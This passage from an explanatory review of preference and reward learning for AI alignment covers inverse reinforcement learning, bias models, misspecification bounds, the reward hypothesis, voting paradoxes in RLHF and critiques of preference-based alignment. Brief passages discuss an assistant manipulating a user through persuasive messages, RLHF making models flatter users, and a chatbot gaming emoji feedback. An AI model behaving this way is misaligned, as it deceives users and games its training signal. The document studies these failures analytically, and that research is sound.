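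For a human player, this requires knowing which brain activity represents the cards and which represents the chance of winning. In practice, it would be easier to watch what the player does when they know the opponent's hand. Most people would find that conclusive, but only because they already assume the player is trying to get what they want.

The same ambiguity makes manipulation hard to define. Suppose the assistant sends persuasive messages and the commuter starts taking taxis everywhere. The commuter may still be rational and now value taxis more, or the messages may have overridden their judgement without changing their reward. Both explanations fit the recorded choices, but an assistant that adopts the first has a reason to send more messages, especially if taxi rides are easy to arrange.

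### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano had raised a similar difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). The problem is "easy" because the machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

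A complete table of the commuter's behaviour already predicts it perfectly, so more accurate prediction cannot help. A machine that follows the table will oversleep whenever the commuter would. To do better than the commuter, it needs a model of their mistakes, which determines what parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" and expects it to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

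There is also no obvious standard for judging an error model. If we ask what the brain was selected for, the answer is probably reproductive success, which isn't what the commuter wants from a travel assistant. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science would show the question was badly defined.

The argument is much weaker for narrow tasks. When someone drives from one place to another, it's fairly clear what a mistake is, and a simple error model may be good enough. Christiano doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. The argument also applies only to machines meant to do better than people.

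### Modelling ignorance and temptation

One response is to model specific biases explicitly and let the observer infer which of them a person has. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward that arrives after a delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

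Suppose k = 1, and someone values a doughnut at 5 and a vegetarian meal at 10. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is five steps away by a road that passes the shop. At the start, the doughnut is worth 5/4 = 1.25 and the meal 10/6 = 1.67, so the person sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 5 and the meal only 10/3 = 3.33, so they go in. With the ordinary discount factor γ, each extra step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion, so the preference would never reverse.

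Evans and colleagues call this person naive, because they don't foresee their change of heart. A sophisticated person knows that if they take the short road they will end up with a doughnut, which is worth 1.25 when judged from the start. If a six-step road avoids the shop, the meal at the end of it is worth 10/7 = 1.43, so they take that road instead. An observer who assumed ordinary planning would conclude that the naive person wanted a doughnut and that the sophisticated one made an odd mistake.

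The researchers' program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, type of planner and random noise, and calculates how probable each is given the person's route. In one test, someone went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long road to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting gave doughnuts the higher probability. Of 50 people who saw the same three routes, 54% said the person preferred the café. With so few people, this result can't be distinguished from an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply count visits.

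Two other experiments asked people to explain a single route. When 120 participants knew that the walker was well informed and had usually gone to the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation. When participants did not have this information, they more often suggested that the walker didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop, believed that a closed noodle shop was open, or preferred one doughnut shop to the other. The program and the participants agreed on the three most likely explanations for each route.

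These results show that the program's inferences about a person roughly match those other people make, but not that either are right about what the walker wants. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. The program also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result only because the researchers decided in advance which biases to include, and they did not include a planner that always seeks the worst outcome.

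If the observer knows what a person's bias is, the bias can even help the observer infer what the person prefers. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a dangerous hole with two rewards beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

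### Learning the biases from data

Listing biases is risky because the list may be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who knew only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

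They therefore trained a neural network to act as the planner. Given a map and a reward function, the network outputs a policy, and training adjusts both the network and the unknown rewards until the policies match the demonstrations. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two ways of ruling out absurd planners:

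- Give the network some tasks with known rewards, so that it can learn how the person plans before it has to infer any rewards.
- Start the network as a copy of an optimal planner, on the assumption that people are close to optimal, and then let it adapt.

The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents in small mazes, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Six agents acted without noise. One of these was optimal, and the others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other six planned in the same ways but chose their actions with Boltzmann noise. The researchers then planned with each inferred reward and measured what share of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned.

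| How the learner models the demonstrator | Average of all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to make Boltzmann choices | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network that learns from some known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network that starts optimal and adapts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
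| Network that adapts from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning program, near-optimal choices assumed | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming either of the standard ones, but Shah and colleagues say that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs this benefit. Their evidence is the optimal demonstrator, for which an exact planning program reached 98.1%. Without noise, the exact program also did better than the network with known rewards for the five biased demonstrators. With noise, it did worse for five of the six demonstrators and earned less than 10% for two of them. So whether the network's inaccuracy matters more than a wrong assumption about how people plan depends heavily on how noisy their behaviour is.

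The network with a random start is the clearest experimental example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. In new mazes, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the network that started as an optimal planner, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. It had found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour well, though neither meant much on its own.

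All the demonstrators had to be simulated so that the true rewards would be known. Real people may use different shortcuts for different tasks, in which case the first assumption fails.

### When the assumed decision rule is slightly wrong

Any decision rule that researchers write down will be at least a little wrong, so the size of the resulting error matters. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes the standard rules can tolerate, assuming unlimited data.

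If the observer assumes that people always choose optimally, any error in that assumption can lead it to infer the wrong preferences. Assuming Boltzmann choice is safer. A wrong β doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies, and the observer also finds the best policy when the person follows a different rule, provided that in every situation they take the best action more often than any other. For example, the commuter may prefer the bus but take a taxi whenever they oversleep. If they oversleep on 20% of mornings, an assistant that assumes Boltzmann choice still concludes that they prefer the bus. If they oversleep on 60% of mornings, it concludes that they prefer taxis, and more data makes it more certain of this.

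No standard rule is robust to errors in the discount factor or in what the observer believes actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even small errors of this kind are not guaranteed to do little harm, although Skalse and Abate had expected otherwise in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, the rankings are roughly unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 or more from the true one.

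The cause is again potential-based shaping. Suppose the commuter who can stay at home or go to the office discounts at 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. A reward with shaping that cancels out at 0.89 fits the behaviour perfectly. At 0.9, each step that ends at the office adds an error of 0.01 times the office's potential, and over an endless stay these errors add up to a tenth of the potential. If the potential is 20, going to the office looks 2 points worse than it is, which matters little because it is really worth 17. If the potential is 200, it looks 20 points worse, and a machine that plans with the correct discount factor keeps the commuter at home.

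Small errors in the observed behaviour can do even more damage on this scale. Under Boltzmann choice, a commuter who takes the bus on 50.1% of mornings prefers the bus, and one who takes it on 49.9% prefers a taxi, so almost identical behaviour can imply opposite rankings. Skalse and Abate prove that every decision rule that varies smoothly with the reward has this problem. However, the scale ignores how strongly a person prefers one option. If β is known and not tiny, neither commuter would lose much from the wrong booking.

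Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also prove that a tiny error in the decision rule can ruin the inference, at least when actions are continuous. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the observer's data and almost nowhere else, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove that

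expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's real choices and the assumed ones

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving it halves the limit on the error. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices changes with the weights. If behaviour barely depends on a weight, as when the taxi fare hardly varies, c is close to zero and the limit is too loose to be useful.

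The condition is that c is above zero everywhere. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, although it seems safe to assume. Their experiments used small grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, and included demonstrations by real people. In these experiments, small errors in the decision rule did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

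Skalse and Abate object that the condition is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best. They also point out that two sets of weights can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders. The researchers agree that disasters are possible, and mostly disagree about whether to plan for the worst case or the usual one. Restricting the candidate rewards, for example to those without enormous potentials, might rule out the worst cases, but the designer would then have to be sure that the true reward was still among the candidates.

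### People who are still learning

Some mistakes are temporary because the person is still learning. A commuter who has just moved to the city may try several routes before settling on one, and a film service may recommend titles to someone who doesn't yet know they like thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what a predictor can infer about such a person without seeing the rewards. How much it can infer depends on how the person learns.

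The first kind of learner has "no regret", which here means their average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. For example, their total shortfall might be 10 points after 100 mornings and 100 points after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01 points per morning. The learner can use almost any method that eventually works.

A predictor can find good actions for this learner just by copying their previous one. On each morning it predicts a reward of 1 for whatever the commuter did yesterday and 0 for everything else. The predictor's choices are then the commuter's own choices a day late, plus one blind guess on the first morning. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guess costs at most 1 point, so

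predictor's total shortfall ≤ 1 + learner's total shortfall

With several situations, the predictor copies what the learner did last time in the same situation, and the number of situations replaces the 1. If the predictor must name a single action at the end, it can choose the one it predicted most often.

No method can reliably recover how much better the best action is than the alternatives, because a learner may happen to choose it first and never reveal anything about the others. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on the first morning and every morning after that. They have no regret if the bus is worth 1 and a taxi 0, and also none if both are worth 0.5. The difference between bus and taxi is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so any estimate of it is off by at least 0.5 in one of them, however long the predictor watches.

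The second kind of learner makes Boltzmann choices based on their own estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values. They keep trying every option occasionally, and how often they choose each one shows how good they think it is. The predictor estimates the difference in reward between two actions by taking the logarithm of each action's share of past choices, dividing by β and subtracting one result from the other. It has to know β, and also the sum of the rewards, since adding the same amount to all of them wouldn't change the choices.

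Early mistakes affect the estimate less as more choices are observed. Suppose β is 1, and a newcomer takes the bus on half of the first 100 mornings and 80% of mornings after that. After 1,000 mornings, the overall share is 77%, which gives an estimated reward difference of 1.21. After 10,000, the share is 79.7% and the estimate is 1.37, close to the true value of 1.39.

The proof divides the predictor's error into two parts. The first is the chance difference between the recorded share and the probabilities the learner was using, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t mornings. The second is the learner's own error, averaged over the past, which shrinks as they learn. When the learner's total error grows no faster than √t, the first part is larger. With several situations, the same method recovers the long-run value of each action rather than its immediate reward.

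The limit on the error also depends on how often the learner takes their rarest action, and it applies only once they have tried every action at least once. The limit is much looser if the commuter takes a taxi once in a thousand mornings than if they take one every week.

The paper also makes two conjectures about a different measure of error, the divergence between the Boltzmann policies implied by the predicted and true rewards. It conjectures that some method keeps the total divergence over T steps to order β√(|A|T) for a single situation with |A| actions, and to order β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of situations and actions for several situations. Counting already brings the average divergence to zero once the learner has tried everything, because close estimates of the rewards imply similar policies. But the conjectured limits would not get looser when some actions are rare.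 The paper also leaves open whether its existing limits are the best possible.

The assumption that both kinds of learner eventually do what is good for them, apart from some noise, is also normative. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If that person never quits, a predictor that copies yesterday's action will keep recommending smoking.

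## Can what people want be expressed as a reward at all?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO) all assume that some reward function describes what a person wants, even if the person pursues it badly. Researchers have worked out exactly when such a function exists, and some ordinary preferences do not meet the conditions.

### The reward hypothesis

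The strongest form of the assumption is Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. This is a claim about what goals are, unlike "Reward is enough", which was about how intelligence arises.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on what came before. They allow the discount to vary from step to step, and prove that a Markov reward can express such a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. A version of the proof is written in the language Lean, so a computer can check it. The first four conditions in the table come from John von Neumann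 and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility.

| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Being unable to compare poverty in a democracy with comfort in a dictatorship |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Bus over taxi, taxi over tram, tram over bus |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change which is better | Wanting the quickest journey with an average fare of at most £7 |
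| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of death, however small, to save a minute |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Starting two histories with the same step multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Wanting a taxi today only after a bus yesterday |

Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. An indifferent person would take whichever option came with an extra £10, but £10 wouldn't settle the choice for someone who can't compare political freedom with security.

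The £7 limit also violates independence, though less obviously. Taking the bus every day (£2, 40 minutes) is better than taking a taxi every day (£12, 15 minutes), because the taxi exceeds the limit. But if a coin toss puts the commuter on the bus on half of all mornings, taking a taxi on the other half brings the average fare to exactly £7 and the average journey down to 27.5 minutes, so the commuter prefers the taxi for those mornings. No fixed exchange rate between pounds and minutes reproduces these preferences. If a pound counts as much as 2.5 minutes, the bus and taxi tie, and at any other rate one of them is better every day, so an even split is never the single best policy.

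Continuity may fail less often than people think. Someone who says no amount of time saved is worth any risk of death still accepts a small risk whenever they take a taxi.

The last condition is the only one about time. It amounts to this formula, where u is the value of a history h:

u(step, then h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

Since the discount factor γ is never negative, adding the same first step to two options can weaken a preference between them but never reverse it. A commuter who likes variety breaks this rule, because they prefer a taxi on Tuesday if they took the bus on Monday, and the bus if they took a taxi. A promise can also reverse a preference, since a crowded 8:00 train may be the worse choice on most mornings but the right one when the commuter has promised to meet a friend on it.

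Some attitudes to risk also make the best choice depend on what has already happened. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If its goal is to maximise its average total minus a penalty of more than twice the variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. No reward that ignores the first result can make this the only optimal policy.

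The usual remedy is for the state to include the relevant part of the past, such as yesterday's vehicle or the promise. If the state contained the entire history, the first four conditions would be enough, because the reward for each step could be the change in the history's value. But no history repeats, so a learner could hardly apply what it learned from one morning to the next. The hypothesis is therefore most useful when somebody already knows which parts of the past matter.

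Bowling and colleagues point out that evidence of people choosing irrationally doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because its conditions apply to a person's goals and not to how well the person pursues them. Incomparable values challenge it more directly. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals that don't involve such values.

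### Tasks that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already asked whether a designer can always find a Markov reward that makes an agent perform a given task. The task may be a list of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of action. They prove that, for each kind, some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, with any direction acceptable, when its state records only its position.

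A smaller case shows why. Suppose the commuter wants to travel one way by bus and the other by taxi, and doesn't mind which is which. A Markov reward gives four numbers:

- bus in the morning: a
- taxi in the morning: b
- bus in the evening: c
- taxi in the evening: d

The acceptable days have total rewards of a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones have a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the two acceptable days can't both have higher totals than the two unacceptable ones. If the evening state also records the morning's vehicle, a reward can express the preference by giving 1 for an evening trip in a different vehicle.

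Another solution is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some collection of rewards. For the commuter, one reward could count buses and another taxis, with each required to reach 1. The agent must then meet both requirements instead of maximising one total.

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have one. People don't choose tasks at random, so these results are weak evidence about real tasks. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

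They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. To choose a reward, even a designer who knows the task perfectly may therefore need to know where the machine will work.

### When several people judge

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose three colleagues travel together and rank their options like this:

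| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bus | Taxi | Tram |
| Ben | Taxi | Tram | Bus |
| Cara | Tram | Bus | Taxi |

A single score cannot always represent what a majority prefers. Suppose Ann and Cara prefer the bus to a taxi, Ann and Ben prefer a taxi to the tram, and Ben and Cara prefer the tram to the bus. To match each two-to-one majority, a score would have to rank the bus above the taxi, the taxi above the tram, and the tram above the bus, which is impossible. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

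A reward model can be fitted to these votes without raising an error, but the best fit gives all three options the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds majority needs a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Three such gaps add up to 2.08 around the circle, but the gaps between any three numbers must add up to zero when taken in a circle. A policy trained on that reward would keep whatever tendencies it started with.

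Each colleague has a consistent ranking, so a designer could fit a separate reward for each of the three. Somebody would then have to decide how much Ann's points count relative to Ben's, because the comparisons can't show this.

A mistake is a more likely explanation when one person's answers run in a circle. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends imposing axioms such as transitivity in advance, so that a machine supports people's interests instead of imitating their oversights. A program that assumes transitivity would infer "bus over tram" from "bus over taxi" and "taxi over tram" without asking. This reduces the number of questions, but with the three colleagues the program would record the opposite of the majority's view on one pair, and the order of the questions would determine which pair.

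Pooling can overrule a majority even when there is no circle. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with many raters is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each ranking. Suppose three raters rank bus, taxi, tram and two rank taxi, tram, bus. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, the taxi gets 7, the bus 6 and the tram 2. The taxi wins, although most raters prefer the bus. This may be a sensible compromise, since two raters rank the bus last. But if the tram, which nobody ranks first, were left out of the data, the bus would win by three votes to two.

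### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, questions the whole approach. It opposes four ideas it calls "preferentist": that people roughly maximise a reward, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that serving one person means satisfying their preferences, and that serving many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

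The classic defence of complete preferences is that anyone without them can be exploited. Suppose someone can't compare emigrating with staying at home, with or without a £500 bonus for staying. Having no preference against either swap, they could give up staying with the bonus for a chance to emigrate, then give up emigrating to stay without the bonus, and so lose £500. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that such a person can refuse any option worse than one they turned down earlier. This prevents the loss, and it also makes the person's choices in this example identical to those of someone who is indifferent between emigrating and staying with the bonus, so an observer couldn't tell from the choices whether the preferences were complete.

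A second complaint is that a preference shows which option is better but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person judges the options separately by each value, such as honesty or health, then weighs these judgements against each other where possible, and then acts. A reward records only the result of the weighing. It also does not specify what a machine should do when the person's preferences change, particularly if the machine helped to change them.

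They still accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people willingly trade one value against another, such as travel planning. Most of their critique therefore doesn't apply to the commuter's assistant as long as it only books journeys. Problems arise when one system works across many areas of life. If it earns a separate reward for each request and adds them up, it has an incentive to steer the commuter towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

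For such systems, they propose aligning the machine with standards for its role instead of with anyone's preferences. A good assistant would

- remain unsure of what the person wants, and avoid carrying preferences over from one context to another;
- help with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best;
- let the person's values change without manipulating them;
- refuse to harm others.

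The people affected would negotiate these standards, and different systems would have different standards. If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to, or letting each party run its own system where this does little harm to others. They also think people will find it easier to agree on rules than on a way to compare everyone's preferences.

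They argue that RLHF already works partly like this, since raters usually say which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like for themselves. So the proposal changes the question people answer more than it changes the method of learning. A developer who asks "which answer would a good assistant give?" still has to learn from the replies, probably by fitting a score to them. The combined replies of several raters can also still be circular, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A.

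*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) agrees with this critique and adds that even methods meant to reflect diverse views treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preference matching, and criticises RLHF for often making models flatter users and for averaging away contested judgements. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with a machine, so testing whether the machine satisfies those preferences can't show whether it respected the user or persuaded them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts that standards for a role may sometimes override what people prefer.

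*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) keeps the ideal of agreement but proposes that machines use approximations that need fewer resources when full deliberation is impractical. Cameron Pattison of Vanderbilt University defends preference-based alignment, arguing that its lack of fixed principles and its constant updating are strengths because it can reduce obvious harms without waiting for an account of the ideal.

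People can negotiate bad standards. Hypothetical agreement avoids this problem only if the imagined negotiators are better informed or fairer than real ones, and somebody has to specify how they differ.

### Inferring values from other values

If preferences rest on reasons, a machine that knew the reasons could predict preferences that nobody has ever shown. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from the fact that people care about far more than they can demonstrate. Most people have never had to remove a scorpion from their bedroom, but we know they wouldn't want one there, because they value their health and a scorpion would threaten it.

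The proposal is to infer values from other values as well as from actions. Miriam gets a flu vaccine. From this, an observer can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from that, that she wants to avoid flu. The inference also runs the other way, so someone who knows that Miriam wants to avoid flu and trusts vaccines can predict that she will want one. The value V of an outcome o is its own reward r plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x:

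V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what o would cause. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 points to Miriam and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If the vaccine has no appeal in itself, the vaccine is worth 100 × 0.06 = 6 points to her, or nothing if she believes she is already immune.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives a historical example of why the reasons behind a preference matter. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Following the old preference would have grounded every flight. Knowing why landowners wanted that control would have shown that high-altitude flights did them little harm.

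De Font-Reaulx criticises IRL for hiding this structure, since it might infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. The criticism is fair for methods that score one choice at a time. But IRL for tasks with many steps already separates an action's reward from the value of what follows, so with a model of how vaccines affect flu, it could attribute her choice to wanting to avoid flu. It needs the person's own model of the world, including their mistakes. If someone smokes because they wrongly think it is harmless, the formula gives the value they currently place on smoking. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should act on that value or on the value they would place on smoking if they knew the facts.

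The larger difficulty is that the observer has to start the chain of inference from some explanation of the person's behaviour, which may be wrong. The commuter's forty refusals of a motorcycle taxi could come from a fear of crashing or from a dislike of wind and noise. If they fear crashing, they would also refuse a silent electric scooter, but if they dislike wind and noise, they would love an enclosed three-wheeler with a poor safety record. Value-to-value inference extends the observer's explanation to new cases just as readily when that explanation is wrong.

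### Felt reward as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, suggest that people themselves have to find that starting point, using evidence an observer can't see. People often say they thought they wanted something, but tried it and found it disappointing. Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks literally, as reports of a mistaken belief about one's own values. The evidence that corrects the belief is reward, by which they mean feelings such as pleasure and disgust.

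Their example is a plate of escamoles, a Mexican dish. The eater enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then they learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted and lower their opinion. When they hear that the dish is healthy, they raise their opinion again without any new feeling, because they already value health. This is the inference from one value to another that de Font-Reaulx describes. Finally, they reflect that people feel disgust at insects automatically, so the disgust is weak evidence of their values, and they partly discount it.

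Some invented numbers show how the last step works. Suppose the eater starts out 50% sure that escamoles suit their values. They would feel disgust 10% of the time at food that suits their values and 80% at food that doesn't, so feeling disgust lowers their confidence to 11%. Suppose instead that insects also trigger disgust by reflex 90% of the time, whatever the eater's values. Disgust is then likely whether the food suits their values (91%) or not (98%), so it lowers their confidence only to 48%.

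A record of actions doesn't show how the person felt about them. If the commuter tries the new tram once and never again, they may have felt sick, or they may have enjoyed the ride and gone back to the bus out of habit. An assistant should stop suggesting the tram in the first case and mention it again in the second. The omission matters less for choices that people repeat, because feelings gradually shape habits. It matters most for things people do once or twice, such as emigrating. Feelings can't help with an option the person has never tried, so an observer has to infer from the person's other values.

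The argument has two weak points. Its main evidence is how people talk, and people might say "I realised I never wanted that" when their values had changed. More seriously, Wentworth and Lorell don't identify values with what people say, what they choose or how they feel at the time, so nothing we can observe determines what someone's values are. In the example above, an assumption about a reflex moved the answer from 11% to 48%. Splitting a feeling into values and reflexes raises the same problem as splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner. Felt reward is additional evidence, but using it still requires an assumption about which feelings to trust.

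### What data would fill the gap

If felt reward is the missing evidence, designers could collect some of it by asking. Suppose the assistant offers the commuter free tram tickets on ten randomly chosen mornings, including mornings when they would never have taken the tram. It could then record

- how much they expect to enjoy the ride, and what they believe about its speed and safety;
- how they feel during it or just afterwards;
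- a few days later, whether they stand by that feeling, and what they think caused it.

If the ride felt different from what the commuter expected, they would be learning about trams. If they later judged the ride differently from how it felt at the time, the difference would show what they discount, such as a bad mood or one noisy passenger. The mornings would need to be chosen at random because people otherwise mainly try what they expect to like.

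The assistant should also ask separately how much the commuter wants another ride and how much they liked the last one. Sotala cites research showing that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Choices mostly reflect wanting, so an assistant that learns only from them can mistake a compulsion for a value.

People's reports of their preferences also have faults. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Daniel Kahneman showing that people's stated preferences about an experience depend on when someone asks them. Answering a question is also behaviour, so a machine still needs a model of how people arrive at their answers.

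## How well do language models learn from demonstrations and everyday use?

Language models learn a lot from example answers, and in several experiments they learned more when researchers first inferred a reward from those answers. The evidence on everyday use is more mixed. Users' follow-up messages have improved models modestly, mostly after heavy filtering. Training a chatbot to collect heart emojis made it less helpful.

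### Written answers as demonstrations

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) shows that this is behaviour cloning, where the state is the prompt plus the answer so far and the action is the next token. Each token of an answer is therefore a separate training example. From the answer "The next bus leaves at 8:10", the model learns to produce "The" after the prompt, "next" after the prompt plus "The", and so on.

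Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is easier to set up for text than for driving, because adding a token to a text only makes the text longer. The model can therefore generate any number of practice answers without a road map or a simulator. Only a score for those answers is missing, and IRL infers it from the demonstrations.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this by adding one term to the usual fine-tuning loss for each token:

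loss = −ln π(a|s) + w × (ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′))²

V(s) is the value the model assigns to the text so far, V(s′) is the value it assigns after adding token a, and w sets the strength of the new term. With w = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that could explain a policy, with β set to 1. Squaring this expression favours small rewards and ties each token's probability to the value of the text that follows.

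The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters and on a PaLM 2 model. The tasks were summarising, translating and solving school mathematics problems. IRL improved the task scores slightly and made the answers more varied, which may help if people later compare several answers to the same prompt. It needed a modest amount of extra computing, with each update taking 196 milliseconds instead of 189 for the smallest T5 model they timed and 1,355 instead of 1,031 for the largest.

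Letting the model also practise on its own text added variety but barely raised the task scores. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can't delete a word, so practice can't teach it to recover from a mistake the way a driver can. If so, the classic argument for IRL over cloning, that it keeps small errors from building up, may matter less for text than for driving.

They also checked whether the inferred rewards tracked the quality of the answers. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings, the rewards correlated at 0.64 with a standard score for summaries, at 0.43 with scores for translations, and at only 0.17 with whether a mathematics answer was correct. For ordinary fine-tuning, the correlations were all close to zero. The summary and translation scores measure overlap with a reference text, so their higher correlations may partly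 reflect a reward that favours text resembling the demonstrations.

### A reward that learns who wrote the answer

A simpler source of reward is a classifier that distinguishes demonstrations from the model's own answers, as in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). But the classifier may learn to identify who wrote an answer rather than assess its quality.

Suppose a travel agent writes demonstrations for the commuter's assistant. The agent says "timetable" in 90% of answers, while the assistant does so in 10% and otherwise says "schedule". The agent names the right train 95% of the time and the assistant 80%. If the two features are independent, the best classifier for telling the agent's answers from the assistant's adds 4.4 to the log-odds that the agent wrote an answer when it says "timetable" rather than "schedule", but only 1.6 when it names the right train rather than a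 wrong one. If these log-odds were its reward, the assistant would get a higher reward for naming a wrong train and saying "timetable" than for naming the right train and saying "schedule".

Sun and van der Schaar found that reward models trained in this naive way chose worse answers than their alternative did. GPT-4 had written their demonstrations, so the reward models could learn to distinguish GPT-4's writing from a smaller model's. If people write the demonstrations, the same classifier could learn to distinguish human from machine text.

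Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. The demonstrations themselves are left out of the classifier's training data. Both sets of answers now come from nearly the same model, so they differ only in what fine-tuning changed. This removes quirks that the model can't imitate, but a quirk that it picks up in fine-tuning, such as saying "timetable", will still earn a reward.

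To test the rewards, the researchers had the fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 then judged the results:

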